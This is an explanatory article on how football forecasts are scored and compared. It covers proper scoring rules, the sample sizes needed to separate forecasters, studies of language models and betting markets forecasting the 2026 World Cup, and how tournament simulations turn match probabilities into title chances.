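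The second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by 0.05² + 0.02² + 0.03², or 0.0038. But in any one match, the gap between the two scores is much larger, and either forecaster can have the better score.

| Result | Brier, 54/23/23 | Brier, 49/25/26 | Lead for the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite wins | 0.317 | 0.390 | +0.073 |
| Draw | 0.937 | 0.870 | −0.067 |
| Underdog wins | 0.937 | 0.850 | −0.087 |

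The lead has a mean of 0.0038 and a standard deviation of 0.075. Over n matches the mean total grows in proportion to n, and the standard deviation grows only with √n, so

Z = 0.0038 × n / (0.075 × √n) = 0.051 × √n

This is the same calculation as for a favourite in a long game. After 104 matches, Z is 0.52, and the worse forecaster has a 30% chance of having the better average. After the 380 matches of a Premier League season, that chance is still 16%. The better forecaster is 95% likely to be ahead only after about 1,060 matches, or nearly three seasons.

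The choice of scoring rule barely changes the number of matches needed. The same calculation gives about 1,060 for the logarithmic score and about 1,080 for the RPS. The size of the error matters far more, since an error twice as large takes about a quarter as many matches to detect. Showing that 54/23/23 is better than a pick made with certainty takes about a dozen.

Both forecasters must also predict the same matches. If they predicted different ones, the luck in their results would no longer cancel, and the comparison would need about 28,000 matches from each forecaster.

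Comparisons on real matches have the same limits. In *Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football*, Diniz, Izbicki and colleagues (2017) scored five models on 1,710 matches from nine seasons of Brazil's top division. The average Brier scores ranged from 0.616 to 0.635, with standard errors between 0.005 and 0.009. All five models were clearly better than giving each result a one-in-three chance, but they differed so little from each other that Diniz and colleagues describe their performance as similar.

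### Do full scores help to predict results?

Two of the Brazilian models used goals, and the other three used only wins, draws and losses. One of those three can be calculated by hand. Before a match in 2014, Grêmio had six wins, two draws and one defeat at home, and Atlético Paranaense had two wins, three draws and four defeats away. The method adds one to each count so that no result is treated as impossible. Grêmio's home record then gives chances of 7/12, 3/12 and 2/12 for a home win, draw and away win, and Atlético's away record gives 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. Averaging the two gives 50%, 29% and 21%. This method scored 0.624, between the two goal-based models at 0.616 and 0.629. The better goal-based model also used results from the previous twelve months, while the simple method used only the current season.

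Koopman and Lit made a much larger comparison, with almost 15,000 forecasts from six leagues. They fitted three kinds of model to the seasons from 1999 to 2009, then forecast the next seven seasons round by round, refitting the models after each round. The first kind used both teams' goals, with a bivariate Poisson distribution; the second used only the goal difference, with a Skellam distribution; and the third, an ordered probit model, used only the result. The ordered probit model gives each team one overall strength, adds random noise to the difference between the two strengths, and uses two cut-off points to divide the total into home win, draw and away win. In the versions below, all three models let team strengths change from week to week.

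| League | RPS, both scores | RPS, goal difference | RPS, result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 0.1984 | 0.1981 | 0.1996 |
| Germany | 0.2089 | 0.2089 | 0.2103 |
| Spain | 0.1916 | 0.1918 | 0.1929 |
| Italy | 0.2005 | 0.2007 | 0.2019 |
| France | 0.2060 | 0.2059 | 0.2067 |
| Netherlands | 0.1936 | 0.1941 | 0.1934 |

Using goals helps a model forecast results. The model that used only results was significantly worse than the best model in England, Germany, Spain and Italy. The difference was not significant in France, and in the Netherlands the result-only model was slightly better. The gain comes from the goal difference, since a model given only that forecasts results almost as well as one given both teams' scores.

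Using goals improves the RPS only modestly, by about 0.001 on average over the six leagues. The error in the example above (49/25/26 instead of 54/23/23) worsens it by 0.0017. Letting team strengths change over time improved the goal-based model by about 0.006. Koopman and Lit also tried a bivariate negative binomial distribution and found no improvement, so better estimates of the teams again matter more than a better-shaped distribution.

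### Language models against the betting market

The 2026 World Cup let researchers test language models on matches whose results could not have been in the models' training data. Some benchmarks, such as *AI World Cup 2026*, collected picks for the whole tournament. Others collected probabilities, which can be scored with a proper scoring rule.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four assistants to forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. Each assistant searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw and loss after 90 minutes, and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. The benchmark, WC2026-Agents, compares the assistants' probabilities with those from bookmakers' odds, after removing the bookmaker's margin.

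| Forecaster | Results right | Brier | Logarithmic | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – |

No assistant beat the market on the Brier score, where the market led Claude by 0.0017, but Claude and Grok beat it on the logarithmic score. In the worked example, luck alone moves the gap between two forecasters by about 0.007 over 104 matches, so the table can't show whether the market or the best assistants were better. The order also changed in the 32 knockout matches, where every assistant except Gemini had a better Brier score than the market.

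One match can decide the ranking when forecasts' average scores are this close. The market gave Spain an 89% chance against Cape Verde, and the match ended 0–0. A forecast of 89/8/3 scores 1.64 for that match, and a more cautious forecast of 80/14/6 scores 1.38. Averaged over 104 matches, the difference is 0.0025 per match, which is more than the market's lead.

The assistants were also hard to separate because they agreed so often. All four had the same favourite in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Ding and colleagues find that all four were underconfident, since their favourites won more often than they predicted. But the market was also underconfident in these matches. Teams it rated at about 62% won 78% of the time, so the tournament had fewer upsets than expected.

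Betting returns differed more than the probabilities did, mostly because the assistants bet differently. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and lost 24% on them. Grok nearly always backed the favourite and made about 10%, as much as it would have made by staking $100 on the market's favourite in every match. The tournament happened to suit favourites. Profit is therefore an even noisier measure of forecasting skill than the scores.

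### More forecasts, but the same 104 results

Schröder and colleagues collected far more forecasts for LLM-SoccerArena, 8,736 in total. Seven models predicted every match at three times, with and without web search, and with the questions in two orders. Having more forecasts makes it easier to compare these conditions, but they still cover only 104 match results.

In the main comparison, which used forecasts made a day before kick-off, the models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. None of the 21 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.433 to 0.587, which contained every other model's average. With web search, two hours before kick-off, Gemini scored 0.497, almost the same as the 0.498 for bookmakers' closing odds.

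The market's score differs by about 0.03 between the two studies, far more than the gap between the market and the best model in either. Ding and colleagues used early odds, mostly from one bookmaker, while Schröder and colleagues used a consensus of closing odds. Closing odds usually contain more information, so the choice of odds may not fully explain the difference. A model's score in one study shouldn't be compared with the market's score in the other.

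Web search improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512 (95% confidence interval for the improvement, 0.004 to 0.040). Making the search-enabled forecasts two hours before kick-off instead of a day before improved their score by only 0.002.

Averaging the seven models' probabilities was only 0.005 better than a typical single model, because their forecasts were so similar. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for picks. Its six models got 63.9% of results right, matching the bookmaker's favourite, and taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

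*WorldCupArena*, a separate study by Wang and colleagues, collected probabilities as well as picks from 13 systems, but it uses the Brier scores for their pre-match forecasts only as part of a composite score. Nine systems received a prepared file of team news, statistics and odds, and the other four searched for information themselves. Three models were tested both ways, and each had a higher composite score with the prepared file on the matches that both versions forecast. Search did help in LLM-SoccerArena, but there the models without it received only basic details of the fixture. Current information therefore seems to help, even when a model doesn't find it for itself.

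Wang and colleagues also gave partial credit for close scorelines. An exact score earns 100, and any other pick earns up to 45 for the right result, 25 for the goal difference, 20 for total goals and 10 for the two teams' separate scores. A 2–1 pick earns about 90 if the match ends 3–1, and a 1–1 pick earns about 45 if it ends 2–1. On this measure the best system scored 68 and the bookmaker's most likely scorelines scored 53, which was the study's clearest advantage over a baseline.

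Much of that gap comes from the S-shaped curve the study applies to the averages before displaying them, which stretches differences near 70. Without the curve, the averages are about 73.8 for the system and 70.6 for the bookmaker. The bookmaker's most likely scoreline is also a poor pick when near misses earn points, for the same reason that 1–1 does badly in prediction games. Because the measure scores only the pick, it gives little evidence about whether the bookmaker's probabilities were worse.

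### Scoring a ranked list of scorelines

Varghese and colleagues had their forecasters name three scorelines for each of the last 56 matches and give each scoreline a probability. This format falls between a single pick and a full distribution. One language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, filled four roles. A statistics specialist worked from results, expected goals and ratings, while a news specialist looked at injuries, tactics and press conferences. A critic then reviewed both forecasts, and a fourth agent used all of this material to make the final forecast. The researchers instructed all four to ignore betting odds.

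The main measure multiplies each of the three stated probabilities by the points that scoreline would earn in the UEFA Predictor game, then adds the products. A higher total is better.

| Forecaster | Main measure | Actual score among the three | Average stated chance of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics specialist | 1.009 | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| News specialist | 1.066 | 41.1% | 38.6% |
| Final agent | 1.030 | 32.1% | 39.3% |
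| Betting market | 1.033 | 41.1% | 35.9% |
| Fixed list of common scores | 0.607 | 25.0% | 33.1% |

The news specialist came first, but the measure is not a proper scoring rule. It rewards exaggeration, as does the competition that awards the stated probability. If the news specialist had always given its first scoreline a probability of 100%, it would have averaged 2.71 instead of 1.07, with no better knowledge of football. It also gave its three scorelines slightly more total probability than the market did. Dividing each average by the total probability stated gives 2.88 for the market and 2.76 for the news specialist, which reverses their order.

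The last two columns offer a rough check of calibration. The final agent gave its scorelines a combined probability of 39% on average, and one of them came up in 32% of matches. With 56 matches, chance typically moves that share by about 6.5 percentage points, so none of the language-model forecasters was clearly miscalibrated. The two specialists also gave the final agent similar forecasts, sharing at least two of their three scorelines in 50 of the 56 matches. In any match, the final agent named at most one scoreline that neither specialist had chosen.

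A fair comparison would require every forecaster to give probabilities for the same outcomes, ideally every possible scoreline. Otherwise, a forecaster could look very accurate by choosing three very unlikely scores and correctly giving each almost no chance.

*From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (Liang, 2026) describes a system that outputs a ranked list of scorelines without probabilities. A Dixon–Coles model with team strengths that change over time first produces a full grid of scoreline probabilities. A language model then uses team news to generate three goal-by-goal scenarios for the match and reorders the most likely scorelines. Liang tested the system on the first 150 matches of the 2025–26 Premier League season.

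The reordered list had the exact score in first place 22 times, against 15 for the grid, and in the top three 46 times, against 40. Neither difference is statistically significant. The test also favored the language model, which made its forecasts after the season had ended and might have had access to some results. Liang had also used the first 100 matches to design the system.

The grid's probabilities can be scored with proper scoring rules, and had a Brier score of 0.587 and a logarithmic score of 0.988. The grid's most likely result was right in 53% of matches, compared with 50% for the result implied by the language model's first scoreline. The reordered list has no Brier or logarithmic score because it ranks scorelines without giving their probabilities.

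Eight of the 150 matches ended 0–0, and the language model never put that score in its top three. In every match, its forecasts gave a first goal a better than even chance. That was sensible each time, since a typical match has less than a 10% chance of finishing goalless, but a chance of about 5% per match still produces about eight goalless draws over 150 matches.

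## What happens when single picks are carried through a whole tournament?

Picking the favourite in every match of a tournament almost certainly produces a bracket with at least one error, because so many picks have to be right. Forecasters therefore simulate the tournament thousands of times and count how often each team wins it. Before the 2026 World Cup, most of these simulations made Spain, the eventual winner, the favourite, with a 14.5% to 26% chance of winning.

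### Five rounds in a row

The 2026 tournament had 48 teams in 12 groups of four. The top two in each group and the eight best third-placed teams went on to five knockout rounds. A team with a 70% chance of winning each knockout match is the clear favourite every time, but its chance of winning all five and taking the title is only 0.7^5, or 17%.

| Chance in each round | Wins four rounds | Wins five rounds |
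|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| 70% | 24.0% | 16.8% |
| 80% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 59.0% |

The 2022 World Cup had 32 teams and four knockout rounds. A team with a 70% chance of winning each knockout match has a 24% chance of winning four in a row, and a fifth round lowers that to 17%. To have an even chance of winning all five, a team needs an 87% chance in each.

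### A bracket of favourites

Rezaei and Samadi published both a simulation and a bracket, using their Poisson model based on Elo histories. For the bracket, they took the projected order of each group, put the teams into FIFA's official slots and advanced the favourite in every tie. The table follows Spain through one of their two versions, which hardly differ. The last column comes from the simulation and gives Spain's chance of winning each round if it gets that far, whoever the opponent is.

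| Round | Opponent in the bracket | Spain's chance against that opponent | Spain's chance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round of 32 | Austria | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Round of 16 | England | 64.7% | 72.9% |
| Quarter-final | Belgium | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Semi-final | France | 53.3% | 67.4% |
| Final | Argentina | 50.7% | 63.8% |
| All five | | 9.9% | 16.6% |

Spain is the favourite in every tie, but has only a 9.9% chance of winning all five. Its chance in the simulation is higher because strong teams such as France and Argentina sometimes lose before they meet Spain. The simulated chances average almost exactly 70% per round.

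The full bracket has 31 ties. Multiplying the favourites' chances together shows that all 31 would win about once in 2.8 million tournaments, even if the bracket started with the right 32 teams in the right slots. Favourites are still much better picks than coin tosses, which would get the whole bracket right once in 2.1 billion tournaments.

The bracket correctly had Spain beating Argentina in the final, and it had three of the four semi-finalists right but only four of the eight quarter-finalists. It had Japan, Brazil, Croatia and Portugal in the quarter-finals instead of England, Morocco, Norway and Switzerland. *Economic resources, sporting efficiency and uncertainty* (2026) counts Norway and Switzerland among the tournament's best-documented surprises.

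The simulation had given Norway a 13% chance of reaching the quarter-finals and Switzerland 19%. The eight teams most likely to reach the quarter-finals had an average chance of 42%, which implied that three or four of them would get there and less likely teams would take the other places. In the event, four of the eight got there.

### How a simulation works

Zeileis (2026), in *Football meets machine learning*, describes how his group simulated the tournament 100,000 times. Each run has the same steps.

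1. The computer draws a score for every group match from the two teams' goal distributions. Mexico against South Africa might end 2–0 in one run and 1–1 in the next.
2. It awards three points for a win and one for a draw, and ranks the teams in each group.
3. It picks the eight best third-placed teams and puts all 32 qualifiers into FIFA's bracket.
4. It draws scores for the knockout matches, settles any draws and advances the winners until one team is left.
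5. It records how far each team got, then starts again from the first match.

If Spain wins 14,500 of the 100,000 runs, its chance of the title is 14.5%.

The second step needs scores as well as results. *2026 World Cup Predictions* (Silver and George, 2026) lists the official order for separating teams: points, results between the tied teams, goal difference, goals scored, disciplinary record and FIFA ranking. Belgium drew its first two matches and scored only once. If every match in its group had ended in a draw, all four teams would have had three points, and Belgium might have finished last.

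The third step makes a team's route hard to predict because the eight third-placed teams can come from 495 combinations of groups, and the combination affects who plays whom. *The uncertainty of a tournament draw* (2025) proposes measuring how much a draw matters to a team by simulating many possible draws and calculating the standard deviation of the team's chance of success across them.

An easy route can give a team a good chance of reaching the later rounds without making it the favourite for the title. In another simulation, by the football modeller ssp3nc3r (2026), England had the best chance of reaching the quarter-finals, at 76%, but Spain was more likely to win the title. England had an 87% chance of winning its projected round-of-16 tie, while Argentina had only a 54% chance of winning its own.

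Forecasters also differ on how to settle a drawn knockout match. Zeileis simulates extra time and tosses a coin only for penalties, whereas Rezaei and Samadi toss the coin after 90 minutes. With the earlier coin toss, the team with a scoring rate of 1.8 against 1.1 has a 65% chance of going through and a 12% chance of winning five such ties. Simulating extra time at a third of the usual scoring rates raises these chances to 67% and 14%.

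A simulation estimates a chance more precisely with more runs. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the chance and N is the number of runs. For Spain, this is about 0.1 percentage points with 100,000 runs and 0.5 with 5,000. Rezaei and Samadi used 5,000, so the half-point gap they found between Spain and Argentina could easily be simulation noise.

Simulating a tournament more times can't correct a poor estimate of a team's strength, because the runs only measure what the model implies. Goldman Sachs simulated the 2018 World Cup a million times and gave Brazil about an 18% chance of winning, KRDO reports. If the model overrated Brazil, that figure was too high regardless of the number of runs.

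### Why team strengths should vary between runs

A simulation that uses the same team strengths in every run treats them as known. A forecaster who overrates a team overrates it in every match, even though the team's luck may change between matches. Drawing new strengths at the start of each run, from the range consistent with the evidence, carries this uncertainty through the tournament.

Suppose a team's chance of winning each match is either 60% throughout the tournament or 80% throughout, and the forecaster considers the two equally likely. The team's chance in any one match is then 70%, but its chance of winning five in a row is the average of 0.6^5 and 0.8^5, which is 20%, rather than 0.7^5, which is 17%. For an outsider whose chance in each match is either 20% or 40%, averaging in the same way gives a title chance of 0.53%, more than double the 0.24% from using 30% for every match.

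Not every team can gain this way, because the teams' title chances must add up to 100%. Opponents' strengths are uncertain too, and the opponents that reach the late rounds are often better than the forecaster thought. A full simulation has to vary every team's strength to account for both effects.

ssp3nc3r drew 4,000 sets of player abilities from a statistical model and simulated 1,000 tournaments with each, for four million in all. Spain's title chance averaged 18%, with a range of 15% to 22% across the sets. Some of that range is probably simulation noise, because 1,000 tournaments measure an 18% chance only to within about 1.2 percentage points.

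The sets also show which rankings are secure. Spain had a better chance than France in 83% of them, but Germany was ahead of Argentina in only 52%, so the order of those two was close to a toss-up. Curaçao's 10% chance of getting out of its group had a wide range, from 2% to 25%, because none of its players appeared in the leagues and competitions the model was trained on.

### The forecasts for 2026

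Zeileis's group combined past results, bookmakers' odds, player ratings and market values to estimate scoring rates for every possible match. Several universities and companies also published forecasts. The University of Liverpool's *Is it Euro 2024 all over again?* (2026) describes a model based on individual players. Euronews (2026) reported data company Opta's forecast, and Reuters' *Spain favorites to win World Cup, Goldman model shows* (2026) covered one by Goldman Sachs. A model from the University of Portsmouth favoured England.

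| Forecast | Simulations | Favourite | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeileis and colleagues | 100,000 | Spain, 14.5% | England and France, 12.4% each |
| Rezaei and Samadi | 5,000 | Spain, 16.6% | Argentina, 16.1% |
| ssp3nc3r | 4,000,000 | Spain, 18% | – |
| Opta, in Euronews | 25,000 | Spain, 16.1% | – |
| Goldman Sachs, in Reuters | – | Spain, 26% | France, 19% |
| University of Liverpool | 1,000 | Spain, 26.1% | England, 17% |
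| University of Portsmouth | 1,000,000 | England, 15.9% | – |

Six of the seven forecasts made Spain the favourite, but they aren't independent. Several of the models rely on Elo ratings, for example. The forecasts differed more for other teams. Zeileis's group gave Germany an 11.2% chance of winning the tournament and Argentina 8.2%, while Rezaei and Samadi gave Germany 3.5% and Argentina 16.1%.

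Rezaei and Samadi's figures are also inconsistent. Under their match probabilities, the United States earns at least three points from its group matches only about a third of the time, and a team with fewer rarely qualifies. Yet their simulation gives the United States a 70% chance of reaching the round of 32. In tests on the two previous World Cups, the model's ranked probability score was 0.085 better than that of a similar model using only current ratings. That improvement is about 14 times what Koopman and Lit gained by letting team strengths change, which seems implausibly large.

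University of Innsbruck's *2026 World Cup* says that the favourite in forecasts by Zeileis's group won the 2010 World Cup, the 2012 European Championship and the 2019 Women's World Cup. The Technical University of Munich, where one of the group works, lists two misses: the 2022 World Cup, where Brazil was the favourite with about a 15% chance but Argentina won, and Euro 2024, where France was the favourite with a 19.2% chance but Spain won. Zeileis adds that the group's favourite failed to win the 2023 Women's World Cup.

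These lists are incomplete, so they don't give a success rate. A perfect record wouldn't be a good sign either, because favourites given a 15% to 20% chance should win only about one tournament in six. Andreas Groll, who leads the group with Zeileis, cares more about whether many of the teams the group expects to go far actually do.

### Ten assistants, one bracket each

*AI World Cup 2026* tested how ten language-model assistants forecast a whole tournament when each had to commit to a single set of picks. Before the tournament began, they all received the same prompt and predicted the scores of all 72 group matches, the group tables and the knockout bracket. They could not revise their picks later.

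| Assistant | Group results right | Exact scores right | Average confidence | Knockout points | Total points | Champion picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 42 | 8 | 61% | 242 | 744 | Spain |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 6 | 63% | 192 | 717 | Brazil |
| Gemini | 44 | 6 | 70% | 192 | 699 | France |
| Qwen 3.7 | 42 | 10 | 72% | 196 | 687 | Argentina |
| DeepSeek | 42 | 6 | 71% | 106 | 599 | Brazil |
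| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 6 | 65% | 68 | 591 | Argentina |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 43 | 5 | 73% | 74 | 568 | France |
| Perplexity | 42 | 8 | 61% | 38 | 552 | Brazil |
| Perplexity Pro | 42 | 10 | 62% | 0 | 530 | Brazil |
| Grok | 42 | 8 | 69% | 0 | 496 | France |

The assistants got 58% to 64% of the group results right, or 42 to 46 of 72 matches, and 7% to 14% of the exact scores. Luck alone typically changes the number of correct results by about four, so the difference is weak evidence of which assistant was better.

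The knockout rounds decided the ranking. Each correctly predicted team earned 2 points for reaching the round of 32, 4 for the round of 16, 6 for the quarter-finals, 8 for the semi-finals and 12 for the final. The correct champion earned another 20, with smaller bonuses for second, third and fourth place. A team picked to win the title could therefore earn up to 52 points, while a perfectly predicted group match earned at most 11. Knockout points correlated with the total at 0.986, compared with 0.055 for group-match points. Perplexity Pro was first after the group stage but finished ninth.

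Bad picks alone can't explain the two scores of zero. With 32 of the 48 teams advancing, any list of 32 different teams must contain at least 16 correct ones, worth 32 points. Those two brackets were probably missing, incomplete or unreadable to the scoring program. Leaving them out barely changes the correlation, but with them included, the ranking partly measures whether an assistant followed the required format. Each assistant also answered only once, and might have produced a different bracket on a second try.

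Stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.06). The assistants gave one confidence figure for each predicted scoreline, averaging 67%. That was far too high for exact scores, of which 10% were right, and somewhat too high for results, of which 60% were right. But the correlation is weak evidence about whether confidence is useful, because the assistants were too similar in accuracy for confidence to distinguish them.

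### What one correct champion proves

Spain beat Argentina 1–0 with a goal in the 106th minute, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). Rezaei and Samadi had given Spain a 50.7% chance in that match. If Argentina had scored instead, their model would have been no worse, but its favourite would have lost. GPT-5.5 Thinking would also have missed the 20 points for naming the champion, which made up most of its 27-point lead. Argentina had nearly gone out in the round of 32, where it needed extra time to beat Cape Verde 3–2, as theScore reports.

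Spain's win slightly favours Goldman Sachs's forecast, which gave Spain a 26% chance, over that of Zeileis's group, which gave 14.5%, because the win was 1.8 times as likely under the higher figure. But if the favourite's true chance were always 14.5%, a forecaster who said so would need about 120 World Cups, or nearly 500 years, to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than one who said 26%.

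When many forecasters each pick a champion, at least one is quite likely to be right. The ten assistants picked four different teams. Zeileis's group gave those teams a combined 40% chance of winning, and Rezaei and Samadi gave them 53%, so it was not very surprising that one assistant picked the winner.

A run of correct picks can also be luck. The investment strategist Joachim Klement named the champions of 2014, 2018 and 2022 with a model based on factors such as national wealth, population and world ranking. If each pick had a 15% chance, three in a row would happen about once in 300 attempts, so among a few hundred people picking independently, someone would probably manage it. Klement has described the model as originally "an exercise in humility", meant to show how unreliable economic models are (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). In ESPN's *Mathematician who correctly predicted three World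 Cup winners in a row*, he compares the streak to tossing a coin.

Klement picked the Netherlands to win the 2026 World Cup, when the prediction market Polymarket gave them a 4% chance. Fox Sports' *Netherlands Leave 2026 World Cup With 16-Year-Old Streak Intact* reports that Morocco eliminated them on penalties. The miss is as little evidence about the model as any one of the earlier successes.

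The final positions of several teams give more evidence of a model's accuracy than the champion alone. Silver Bulletin called its new model "quite accurate" because its two highest-rated teams met in the final and the teams it rated third and fourth finished in those places. The match is impressive, but it comes from one tournament, and a ranking doesn't show the probability the model assigned to that order.

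*AI World Cup 2026* recommends asking future forecasters for every team's chance of reaching each round. With 48 teams and six stages, from the round of 32 to the title, that would give 288 probabilities to check instead of one champion. A forecaster who gave Norway a reasonable chance of reaching the quarter-finals would then get credit for it. The probabilities would not be independent tests, however, because one team's progress means another's elimination.
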